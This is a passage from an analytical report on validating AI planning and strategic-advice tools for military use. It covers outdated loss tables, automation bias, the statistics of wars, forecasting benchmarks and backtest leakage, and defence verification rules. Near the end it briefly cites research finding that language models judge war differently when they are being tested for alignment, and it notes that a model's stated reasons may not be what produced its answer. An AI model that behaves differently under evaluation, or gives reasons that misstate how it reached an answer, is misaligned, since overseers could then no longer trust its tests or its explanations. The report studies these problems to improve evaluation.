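The flaw is easy to see in a planner from the Swedish Defence Research Agency because its designers describe their assumptions clearly. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), by Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, presents a program that decides where to place up to 16 platoons among 14 locations on Rådmansö, near Norrtälje, Sweden. With 16 platoons, there are about two billion billion possible arrangements. The program uses search methods, not a language model. It starts with 256 varied arrangements, simulates each, and keeps modifying the better ones. With ten platoons,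 it needs to assess only about 4,500 arrangements.

The simulation takes its losses from tables by the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth and its rates of advance from field manuals based on historical experience. It ignores terrain and weather. The enemy platoons follow routes from a 2003 demonstration of intelligence sensors that involved no fighting, and any platoon that survives keeps to its route whatever happens elsewhere. An arrangement does well if it destroys much of the enemy's strength and preserves the battalion's own.

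These shortcuts are reasonable for developing a search method, but they could mislead a commander who treats the winning arrangement as advice. An enemy that loses its leading company in an ambush would normally stop or take another route. In the simulation the remaining companies drive on, so repeated ambushes along the known routes could look far more effective than they would be in practice. Separately, the rates in the loss tables may not hold from one war to the next, as happened with older combat models.

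#### A new weapon reverses the ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how much one outdated loss rate can matter. A battalion with 50 armoured vehicles has to take a town, and its staff compares two plans. In the road plan, the vehicles spend two hours on an open road and attack together. In the forest plan, they spend six hours under trees and attack in small groups, which is less effective. In the staff's tables, losses on the way are 2 per cent of the original force per hour on the road and 1 per cent in the forest. Each plan's score is the number of enemy vehicles destroyed minus the number of vehicles the battalion loses.

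The enemy then acquires drones that can find and hit vehicles on open roads. The loss rate there rises to 20 per cent per hour, and everything else stays the same.

| | Road plan, old rate | Road plan, new rate | Forest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost on the way | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Lost in the attack | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Enemy vehicles destroyed | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| **Score** | **13** | **−5** | **4** |

The road plan wins by nine points at the old rate but loses by nine at the new one. Its score at the new rate is still too high, because the 30 vehicles that reached the town could hardly fight as well as 48.

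A tool with the old table will recommend the road plan however many battles it simulates. Having it search for better plans could make its recommendation worse, because the old table makes road travel appear to have almost no drawbacks, so the search will favour plans that use roads as much as possible. In general, further optimisation may make a program's best plan depend more on its least accurate assumption.

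The staff can protect itself to some extent without knowing the new rate. The two plans score the same when losses on the road reach 11 per cent per hour. An officer who can't tell whether the true figure is 15 or 25 per cent may still be fairly sure that it is above 11. A tool that reported this threshold beside its recommendation would be more useful than one that reported only the scores, though the staff would still have to suspect the road figure.

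#### The same tool on both sides

Testing plans against a thinking enemy should expose some of these errors, but how well this works depends on where the enemy's ideas come from. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that the Air Force plans to use the same COA tools for its own side and for the adversary. If a tool leaves out drone attacks on roads when it plans the battalion's move, it may also leave them out when it plays the enemy. The wargame would then fail to expose the flaw in the road plan, just as the table did.

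Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, accepted that adversaries may think differently. He said the service doesn't really know how to represent the fog of war, and suggested that AI personas of commanders might help. Such personas need testing before they are used, because the simulated pacifists and sociopaths in the study by Lamparth and colleagues played alike.

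### Ukraine as training data

*Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026) notes reports that the United States used AI in planning its operations in Venezuela and Iran, which the commander of US Central Command has confirmed. No public record shows how good the resulting advice was. There is more evidence from Ukraine, but most of it is about weapons rather than planning tools.

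Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the figure was about 6 per cent, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. A staff that wanted seven hits would have needed ten shells at first and about 117 six weeks later. Excalibur is not a trained AI system, but any planning tool trained on the first figure, or given it in a spreadsheet, would have been badly wrong within two months.

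Countermeasures can also become obsolete. Both armies came to rely on jamming the radio links of small drones, then both began to fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. A tool trained on the earlier fighting might reasonably recommend more jammers and leave a column exposed to fibre-optic drones.

Developers have plenty of recent data to choose from. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train AI models on his country's combat data. For the allies, this data is clearly better than old manuals and data from wars fought before cheap drones.

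The two million hours of video all come from one war, which could also become the next "last war". How well the data carry over depends on what a model learns from them. A program that learns to recognise a tank under branches will probably still recognise one elsewhere. Lessons about how to fight are less certain to carry over, because they reflect a long land front, short-range drones in huge numbers, and two air forces that mostly cannot operate freely over enemy territory. A war over Taiwan would involve long distances across water, where many of those lessons may not apply.

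The footage also has gaps. A drone's camera records the vehicles its crew found, so a model trained on the video gets few examples of how other vehicles stayed hidden. If crews are more likely to save video of successful attacks than of failed ones, the model will also overestimate how often attacks succeed.

Frequent retraining would help only if it kept pace with the enemy. If it takes four months to collect footage, train a model and deliver it to units, and the enemy changes its methods every two, the model will always be about two changes behind. Putting figures that soon go out of date in the prompt, as the DASH-3 teams did with their weapons data, is much faster, but it works only if the model follows the new figures when they conflict with its training. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes David Ware, a consultant at McKinsey, as warning that a targeting model trained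 on historical information will be biased towards it.

### How far officers defer to AI advice

Officials nearly always answer these concerns by promising that a person will check the plan, as General Claude did after DASH-2. That check is less useful if officers accept most of what a tool gives them, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

According to Chapa and Cantu, the Marine students were keener to use the language model when they worked outside their own specialities. An artillery officer acting as a logistics planner was eager for its help, whereas officers working in their own fields often found its answers redundant. This is a natural way to use an adviser, but it means that the officers who rely most on the tool are the least able to notice that a supply rate is ten years old.

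In DASH-3, the participants' trust grew as they worked with the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. She treated them as a starting point, which seems sensible. But a plan that is 80 per cent right is safe only if its user can find the errors, and the Air Force has not reported how often the participants found them.

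*Enhancing Mission Analysis* discusses automation bias. It accepts that polished text, fluent in doctrine, may persuade a staff to stop arguing, and that junior officers may lose skills they no longer practise, but it argues that training and human oversight reduce these risks. The staff college experiment tested neither claim, because it compared the work of two teams and did not examine the judgment of officers who had to accept or reject AI advice.

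More direct evidence comes from an experiment published in 2024, in which the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them more deferential to AI than no course would. But identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging a battle plan, and trained officers may be more used to questioning advice.

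Some officers want AI to become routine in their training. Delaporte quotes a January 2026 article that called for AI-based wargames to be the default in all of the Army staff college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. It also called for every officer to learn to check and override AI results quickly. That training would be a better safeguard than general warnings, provided instructors test whether officers can do it.

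Researchers could measure how carefully officers check a tool's plans by planting errors. Each officer would receive several plans, one of which relied on a loss rate that the day's intelligence report contradicted. Most of the plans would have to be sound, because an officer who rejected everything from a machine would catch the planted error without checking anything. Researchers would tell half the officers that an AI tool wrote the plans and the other half that a colleague did. Comparing the share who caught the error in each group would show how much the label mattered, and repeating the exercise under a time limit would show how pressure affects checking. None of the published accounts of these trials describes such a test.

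## What the statistics of past conflicts allow anyone to predict

The trials of planning tools judged plans against a simulation, a rubric or another staff's work, never against a real war. One remedy would be to have a tool predict the outcome of each past conflict and count how often it is right. This works only if the historical record has enough conflicts, the old ones still resemble the next war, and the tool has no information about how they ended.

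### What the records contain

The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* covers wars since 1816, although its list of wars between states stops in 2007. To be included in that list, a conflict needs sustained fighting between states' armed forces and at least 1,000 battle deaths. The project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases up to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. It has about 300 disputes for 1993 to 2001 alone, but many entries have contained errors. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little made major changes to 34 per cent of the data, including dates, outcomes and deaths.

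The International Crisis Behavior Project lists 512 crises between 1918 and 2021 in which leaders faced a threat to important values, little time and a raised chance of fighting. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts armed conflicts each year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, of which 13 killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year. The programme also records individual violent events from 1989 onward. The 2019 release contained 152,616 events, according to *Data sources*, a chapter from a project that used it.

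The number of past wars falls quickly as they become more like the ones that worry planners most. The counts below come from the Correlates of War lists, as reported in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) and *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025).

| Kind of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Violent events, 1989–2018 | 152,616 |
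| International crises, 1918–2021 | 512 |
| Civil wars since 1946 | 191 |
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 95 |
| Interstate wars since 1946 | 38 |
| Wars with major powers on both sides since 1816 | About 10 |
| Wars between nuclear-armed states | 1 |
| Nuclear wars between states | 0 |

The count of ten wars between major powers depends on which states qualify as major powers. The ten are the Crimean War, the European wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, the two world wars, two Soviet-Japanese border wars in the 1930s, and the Korean War, in which China fought the United States. India and Pakistan fought the only war between nuclear-armed states, at Kargil in 1999. The only nuclear attacks, in 1945, struck Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

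### Why the average war is a poor guide

Wars vary in size far more than most quantities people average. The median interstate war since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. That one war adds about 175,000 deaths to the average for all 95 wars.

In the 1940s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset estimates that the chance of a war killing at least *x* people is:

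P(deaths ≥ *x*) ∝ *x*^(−0.53)

A tenfold increase in size therefore makes a war only about 3.4 times rarer. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, about 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass thousands of tiny ones and feel sure of the average height before meeting a giant far above it.

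With an exponent this low, the formula has no finite average, so the average of recorded wars never settles as more are added. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found the same problem in 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. They noted that the true average must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. After scaling the deaths to today's population and allowing for this limit, they estimated an average of about 37 million deaths for conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths. The plain average of the same conflicts was 18 million. The higher figure is very uncertain because it depends on extending a curve beyond anything that has happened, but a planner who relied on the plain average would probably be too optimistic.

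### Whether large wars have become rarer

No war since 1945 has come close to the size of the Second World War. If this "long peace" reflects a real change, older wars are a worse guide to the next one. If it is luck, planners should expect another very large war.

Clauset tested whether luck could explain the scarcity of large wars after 1939 by simulating histories in which the chance of a war being large never changes. He kept the dates of the 95 wars and gave each a size drawn at random from the real sizes. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. The world had 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939 but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. In the simulations, 62 per cent of histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, and 11 per cent contained a burst of large wars like that of 1914 to 1939.

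He then estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before it stood out from chance. Even with no large wars, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, published in Nautilus, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and where, might shorten the wait.

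Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion by looking at the gaps between wars. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have come 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, about half the gaps should last 60 years or more. The data therefore don't support a decline in war, although Cirillo and Taleb say the data don't rule one out either.

The best-known case for a decline is the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Pinker measures deaths relative to population, which is the right measure of one person's risk. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes a war in Yemen would be more violent if Canada had more people, and that it almost guarantees a decline because the population has grown so much. In response to the claim that nothing changed, Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat make the good point that researchers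 should compare the years before and after 1945 directly. A test with few large wars can easily miss a real difference.

Several researchers have since searched for *change points*, dates at which splitting the record in two describes it better than treating it as one series. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a method that doesn't assume where the breaks are and penalises each extra one. They found breaks around 1910 and 1950 and, less consistently, around the 1830s and 1994. They found none in wars between non-state groups, which is some evidence that the method doesn't find breaks everywhere. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also chose 1950 as the most likely date for a break in wars between states. According to Apollon, Hjort considers 1945 and the end of the Vietnam War possible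 too.

These studies are fairly good evidence that the first half of the twentieth century was unusually violent, but they don't show that the calmer period will last. Uppsala University counted two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. The increase is worrying, although Uppsala's threshold is much lower than the 1,000 deaths used for the Correlates of War list, so the eight conflicts are not eight new wars.

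Settling the dispute over whether wars changed around 1950 would help a tester less than it seems. If they did, only the 38 wars since 1946 are good evidence. If they didn't, all 95 count, but only as evidence about how often wars start and how many people they kill. A stable rate of war doesn't mean that a plan from 1870 would work today. Clauset finds it mysterious that these statistics could stay stable while weapons, populations and ways of fighting changed so much.

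### How many wars it takes to test an adviser

Suppose a tool answers one yes-or-no question about each war, such as whether the attacker will win, and a coin would be right half the time. The tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of concluding that a coin differs from chance, and wants an 80 per cent chance of recognising a tool that is right 60 per cent of the time. These two requirements supply the 1.96 and the 0.84 in the standard formula:

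*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The tester needs about 194 independent wars. The tool would pass if it got at least 111 of them right, whereas coin flips would get 97 right on average. Clauset finds that a new interstate war has begun every 1.91 years on average, so 194 wars would take about 370 years. The table repeats the calculation for other tools.

| The tool is right | Wars needed | Years at the historical rate |
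|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 783 | About 1,500 |
| 60% of the time | 194 | About 370 |
| 70% of the time | 47 | About 90 |
| 80% of the time | 20 | About 38 |

The 95 wars on the list would be enough to recognise an excellent tool, one that is right 70 per cent of the time, if all the wars were equally relevant and none had appeared in the tool's training data. By comparison, the casualty forecasts of 1991 were all about one war.

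### What a record of zero allows

People sometimes take the absence of nuclear war between states as evidence that crises are safe. If each crisis has the same chance *p* of ending in nuclear war, the chance that *n* crises all pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still gives this clean record a 5 per cent chance of occurring is roughly:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

For all 512 crises on the international list, this limit is about 0.6 per cent per crisis. But most of those crises did not have nuclear-armed states on both sides, and the ones before 1945 could not have ended in nuclear war. If 50 crises were relevant (an invented figure), the limit would be 6 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next ten such crises would be 46 per cent. The record is also consistent with a real rate very close to zero.

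The same calculation shows how hard it would be to detect escalation bias from outcomes. Suppose a tool's advice raised the chance of nuclear war from 1 to 4 per cent per crisis. There would still be a 13 per cent chance of getting through fifty crises without a nuclear war, and the tool's safety record would then look excellent to officials.

### What old wars are worth

Both calculations treat a war from 1850 as being worth as much as one from last year. Suppose instead that each case is worth a fraction *w* of the next, more recent one. The newest case has a weight of 1, the one before it *w*, the one before that *w*², and so on. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally relevant cases that the weighted data are worth, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For an endless series of past cases this gives:

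effective sample size = [1 / (1 − *w*)]² / [1 / (1 − *w*²)] = (1 + *w*) / (1 − *w*)

If *w* is 0.8, the limit is 1.8 / 0.2 = 9 effective cases. The most recent 20 cases provide 8.8 of these, and all earlier wars add only 0.2. With nine effective cases, an estimate of how often a tool is right has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points.

Reaching 194 effective cases would require a *w* of about 0.99. At one war every 1.91 years, a war from the 1890s, before the aeroplane, would then count half as much as one today. That may be about right for the marching pace of infantry, but for the survival of vehicles in the open, even a *w* of 0.8 is probably too high.

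Age is only a rough measure of relevance. An amphibious landing from 1944 may be more useful for studying an invasion of Taiwan than a recent border clash in the mountains. A tester could give more weight to similar cases, but would have to choose those cases before seeing the tool's results, because otherwise it would be easy to pick the wars that the tool got right.

### Why conflict forecasts can look better than they are

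Researchers also run contests to forecast violence, which avoids waiting for whole wars to end. The team behind VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, organises one of the largest. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to forecast the number of deaths in armed conflict. Thirteen teams entered 23 models, according to PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The organisers scored both the forecasts and their uncertainty, because officials need to know about a small chance of disaster even when the most likely outcome is calm.

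Conflict forecasts get much of their accuracy from the fact that violence tends to continue where it has recently occurred. They are much worse at predicting outbreaks in peaceful places, which the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. An earlier VIEWS contest partly dealt with this reliance on recent violence by asking teams to predict the *change* in deaths, so that they could not do well just by repeating last month's figure.

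In an invented example, 30 of 200 countries have an armed conflict this year. Next year 27 of those conflicts continue, three end, and three new ones begin elsewhere. A rule that predicts no change is right about 194 countries, or 97 per cent, but it misses every outbreak. A second model also expects the existing conflicts to continue, but it warns of conflict in ten peaceful countries, including two of the three where it begins. That model is right about 188 countries, or 94 per cent. Most governments would prefer the second model despite its lower accuracy.

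Historical anchoring could go unnoticed for the same reason. In a period when little changes, a tool that always predicts the familiar pattern will score well on overall accuracy. To detect the anchoring, evaluators have to report accuracy separately for the cases where the pattern broke, and there are few of those.

### How language models do on geopolitical questions

Most studies of forecasting by LLMs use the Brier score. For each question, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability the model gave, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

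*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports 2024 results from ForecastBench, a test of forecasting future events in which lower scores are better. The best model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see a crowd's forecast. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.096. Those models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If only 5 per cent of the events in a test happen, someone who answers 10 per cent to every question scores 0.05, about half the superforecasters' score, without knowing anything about the events. The fair comparison is with the *base rate*, the share of events in that test that happened.

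*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) made this comparison with 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models had only the question and could not search for news. On the more recent half of the questions, always giving the base rate scored 0.216, and four Claude models did only slightly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. Newer versions were no more accurate, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. All four models have since been superseded, and access to news would probably have helped them.

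Only 34 of the recent questions were about geopolitics. On these, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, and the small model Qwen 7B scored 0.149, where lower is better. This is too few questions to conclude that Opus 4.1 is better than its successor at forecasting geopolitics, since five answers of 95 per cent for events that didn't happen would account for the whole gap.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes a more realistic test of models, using news from a war in progress. It covers 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, at the start of the war that began with Israeli and American strikes on Iran. The test had 42 questions with checkable answers, and at each moment the models received only what the public could have known by then. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters, such as disruption to energy supplies, than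 on political ones involving several governments. At first they predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, but their forecasts shifted toward a longer war as news arrived.

That early optimism might be historical anchoring, since many confrontations in the region had ended quickly, but many human analysts may have expected the same. The shift shows at least that the models responded to new facts. All 42 questions concern the same ten days or so of one war, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 42 independent cases. A model that misjudged Iran's willingness to keep fighting would probably get many of them wrong.

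### How leaked outcomes inflate a backtest

A backtest checks a forecasting method on past events whose outcomes are already known. It is the only quick way to test a tool on many wars, but it is open to the same contamination as the replays of 1914. If a model remembers the answer to a share *L* of the questions and is right on a share *A* of the others, its measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = *L* + (1 − *L*) × *A*

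A model that has memorised one outcome in five and guesses the rest at random scores 60 per cent on average (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The sample of 194 wars was meant to distinguish exactly this score from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Memorisation biases the score, and neither more wars nor more runs would remove that bias.

Leaks of later information into a forecasting test are difficult to stop. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know what happened fails to reproduce real ignorance, according to research that both Li, Li and Cong and Li, Li and Zhou cite. Deleting exact copies of the test from the training text leaves paraphrases and translations. A search tool can return an article updated after the event. The choice of questions can also reveal something about what happened. Li, Li and Zhou chose their 11 moments after seeing how the first weeks went, and a question about missiles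 and Cyprus is a hint that Cyprus may matter.

Testing a model on questions resolved after its training cutoff, the date after which it has no training text, reduces the risk that it has already seen the answers, if the tester gets the cutoff right. Li, Li and Cong treated questions as new if they were resolved on or after 30 June 2025. But they list a cutoff of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so those models could have learned some of the answers. The later cutoffs don't seem to have helped those models much, because the best score came from Opus 4.1, whose cutoff was in March 2025.

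Memory seems to help the Claude models most with famous events. On the older questions, the models did at least as well on prominent events (those whose questions were heavily traded) as on obscure ones, whereas on the newer questions they did worse on the prominent ones. Almost every war that a military would use in a backtest is famous, so leaks could matter there even though the models did no better on the older questions overall.

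### Whether smaller events can fill the gap

The strongest reply to all this is that past wars contain hundreds of thousands of smaller events, such as battles, air raids, ceasefires and threats. Developers could train or test a tool on these without waiting for another war. Gartzke, Lindsay and colleagues (2022) provide similar data on diplomacy. They compare international relations to chess and use the narratives of the International Crisis Behavior Project to break a century of crises into individual moves.

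For narrow questions this reply is right. Thousands of recorded drone attacks can show how often a certain drone hits a moving truck, and a tool that gets this wrong will soon be found out. But events in the same war share commanders, weapons and terrain, so they are not independent. If a tester has *n* events, with *m* from each war, and the outcomes of two events in the same war have a correlation of ρ, then:

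effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If a dataset has 1,000 attacks from each of ten wars, and attacks within the same war have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 attacks provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many attacks from the same wars would raise that number only to about 100, while adding another war would raise it by about ten.

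Strategic questions are even harder to answer, because many of them arise only once in a war. A war can include many artillery strikes, but it offers at most one case of whether a government will surrender after losing its capital. Crises that ended peacefully can help with questions about threats and concessions, but they may have ended peacefully because they differed from the crises that led to war.

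The power law that fits large interstate wars is a poorer fit for interstate wars with fewer than 7,061 deaths. Clauset takes this as a hint that different processes may produce small and large wars. He also warns against enlarging the sample with civil wars, because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large.

Clauset and colleagues later tested the reply by studying how fighting grows or shrinks from one year to the next. They had 1,415 year-to-year changes from 188 civil wars between 1946 and 2008, but only 97 from 18 interstate wars. In any further year of fighting, deaths had about a 10 per cent chance of roughly doubling and a 1 per cent chance of rising at least tenfold.

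The changes in interstate wars looked statistically similar to those in civil wars, so the researchers used the civil-war data to simulate both. The simulation closely reproduced the real range of sizes for civil wars. For interstate wars, it came closest after the researchers multiplied the deaths in the first year by 20 and let the fighting escalate or subside twice as often. These adjustments are reasonable, but the researchers chose them knowing the sizes they had to match, which a planner facing a new kind of war would not know.

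The forecasts were extremely broad even though civil-war data are plentiful. For a hypothetical civil war in a large country such as India or the United States, most of the simulated totals were between 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. This range is a reason to distrust precise casualty estimates, but it would not help a commander choose between two plans.

The smaller conflicts were also a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. Very bloody civil wars tended to become less intense the following year, while large interstate wars showed no such tendency. A tool that learned about escalation mainly from civil wars would therefore predict that a very bloody interstate war will start to calm down, although the few available cases suggest it is just as likely to get worse.

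## How strategic advice from AI can be validated when wars are few

An armed force choosing a planning tool now would have to wait centuries for enough wars to test it, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. Military modellers have long had to do the same with simulations. They ask whether a simulation does what its designers intended, whether it is accurate enough for a particular job, and whether someone with authority has approved it for that job.

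### Verification, validation and accreditation

DoD (2024), the US Department of Defense's current instruction on models and simulations, distinguishes verification, validation and accreditation. *Verification* checks that a program matches its developer's description and specifications. *Validation* determines how accurately the program represents the real world for a specific intended use. *Accreditation* is the official certification that the program is acceptable for a specific purpose.

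In the example of the battalion choosing between a road and a forest, a program that applied the old loss rates correctly would pass verification. It might also have passed validation before the enemy acquired drones, but it would fail afterwards, even though its code had not changed. An official could still accredit it for teaching students how to compare routes.

The instruction requires a detailed statement of the program's intended use, including the class of problem, how people will apply the program, and the kind of output it produces. "Supports planning" would not be enough. The records must also identify the program's version, its assumptions and limits, and the source and date of its data. The date matters most for the worry that a tool encodes the last war, because it shows readers that a loss rate, for example, comes from 1991.

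Stricter rules apply to simulations that stand in for live tests of weapons. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to set acceptance criteria at the start. They may not accredit a simulation for conditions that their validation did not cover, and they must review any earlier validation before a new use. The manual also requires them to check combinations of accredited models, because the models' assumptions may conflict. A chain of planning tools, like the one in the Air Force's MASH experiment, needs the same check.

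The instruction doesn't mention LLMs, and these rules fit them imperfectly. A tester can ask how accurately an LLM playing the enemy represents that enemy, but an LLM that answers an officer's questions doesn't represent anything in particular. Verification is also difficult, because no specification lists the right answers to questions about blockades. Testers can still verify the software around the model, such as the search step that fetches documents.

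The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority on validating simulated foreign forces. This makes one agency responsible for how the enemy is portrayed, but its director admitted a bad assessment of Ukraine's will to fight in 2022.

### Why one outcome cannot grade the advice

Strategic advice is harder to validate than a weapons simulation, which testers can check by firing a missile and comparing the result with the prediction. Each crisis provides at most one outcome to compare with the advice, and that outcome can be bad even if the advice was good.

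Suppose a good tool's plans succeed 70 per cent of the time, a poor tool's plans succeed 40 per cent of the time, and an officer thinks their tool is equally likely to be good or poor. If the first plan fails, the chance that the tool is good falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If it succeeds, the chance rises to 64 per cent. Neither result should change the officer's mind much, though a commander who has just lost a battle may give the failure too much weight.

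A government that imposes a blockade can never find out how the same crisis would have gone if it had negotiated. Medical researchers get around this problem by assigning treatments at random to many patients, but no government will decide at random whether to go to war. A peaceful outcome can also make a dangerous decision look wise, because a blockade with a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war would still end peacefully two times in three.

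Wargamers have a partial answer, which is to study the reasoning instead of the result. According to Cohen, good designers investigate processes more than outcomes. Epstein's study of AI umpires cites the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin for the view that a game's main product should be the reasoning behind the players' decisions. An LLM's reasoning is harder to get, because the reasons it states may not be what produced its answer. Testers therefore have to learn what the advice depends on by changing the conditions and seeing whether the advice changes.

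### Expert review and altered facts

Experts can catch plans that are illegal, impossible or inconsistent, such as one that uses infrared-guided weapons in cloud. They can also check the tests used to evaluate the AI. For the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues had one specialist write each scenario, a second review it and a third person check it. Military officers then reviewed a subset of the scenarios and judged all of those valid.

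That is good evidence that the questions were sensible, but it isn't evidence about the models' answers. Reviewers may also share a preference for plans that resemble the wars they studied. In Epstein's experiment, the spread of ratings within a panel of AI judges did not show which rulings were fragile. The spread within a human panel may be more informative. It helps if reviewers write their own answer first and then grade the tool's plan without knowing where it came from.

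Changing one relevant fact in a scenario gives more direct evidence about anchoring. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* offers a good template. It scripted nine rounds of a crisis, let the model decide only the tenth, and varied only the language. A staff could keep those nine rounds and change a missile's range instead.

This method works only for facts that the tester thinks to change and whose effect is clear. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested, a problem named in the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). Testers can reduce this risk by making test scenarios look like the staff's ordinary briefings.

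### Problems with known answers

Some games are simple enough for mathematicians to calculate the best strategy. League and Dawson propose comparing models' play with that strategy, or with the best policies that reinforcement learning can find.

A small blockade game shows how the comparison would work. A smuggler heads for either a northern or a southern port, and the navy can guard only one. A cargo that gets through is worth 3 in the north and 1 in the south, while a cargo that meets the navy is worth nothing. If the navy guards the north with probability *p*, the smuggler can expect 3(1 − *p*) from going north and *p* from going south. The navy does best when the two are equal:

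3(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = 0.75

The navy should therefore guard the north three-quarters of the time, which limits the smuggler's average gain to 0.75. If it always guarded the more valuable port, a smuggler who noticed could go south and collect 1 every time. A tester can run the model a few hundred times and check whether it guards the north about 75 per cent of the time. The tester can then give the cargoes arbitrary new values, so that there is no well-known answer for the model to repeat, and check whether its choices change to match.

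In a real blockade, someone would have to assign values to outcomes such as a sunk merchant ship or a humiliated government, and the "optimal" strategy would depend on those values. A policy from reinforcement learning would also depend on the simulator. Failure in a solved game is therefore more informative than success. A model that can't adjust to new cargo values probably shouldn't be trusted to advise on a real strait, but success shows only that a model can handle a game with two ports.

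Evaluators can check dated forecasts against real events. During a blockade, a tool could predict on Monday how many merchant ships will reach port by Friday. The actual count can't have leaked into the tool's training data. DoD's manual calls for a similar cycle of prediction, live test and refinement in weapons testing.

A few months of forecasts would produce plenty of scores, although events in the same crisis are far from independent. The scores would show whether the tool can predict shipping, but not whether it can predict when a government will back down. A tool that forecasts accurately can also give bad advice, for example if it gives too much weight to ending the crisis quickly.

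### Human baselines, stress tests and records

Human baselines can reveal escalation bias. League and Dawson would use them to test whether models play like people, not to prove the models' moves correct. This is sensible because officers and a tool can make the same mistake.

In a stress test, testers look for conditions in which the advice goes wrong, without estimating how likely those conditions are. Ten uncertain factors with three settings each give 59,049 possible futures, so testers have to sample them and then test more combinations near any failures they find.

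*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* simulates a crisis between two invented countries 20 times with each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. The paper cautions against putting much trust in the raw probabilities. The results show that the leaders' aims affected the simulation, but not that two real hawkish leaders would go to war 70 per cent of the time.

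Stress tests can't cover a future that their designers failed to imagine, and a badly built test can cause the failure it detects. Epstein suggests showing, before any run, that an alternative to that failure, such as restraint, is possible in the test.

Records of real advice are the slowest source of evidence. A useful log would include the model version, the briefing, every answer and the reasons given for it, and what the officers did next. Years later, reviewers could see whether the tool kept missing the same kind of change, and run old briefings through a new version. The outcomes would still be hard to interpret, partly because officers act on the advice. If a tool warns of an ambush and the convoy takes another route, nobody will learn whether the warning was right.

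Readers can also use a log to check how much evidence supports a conclusion. One published finding from the exercise that Epstein studied rested on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed every time he reran a judge.

### Safety cases and five failure modes

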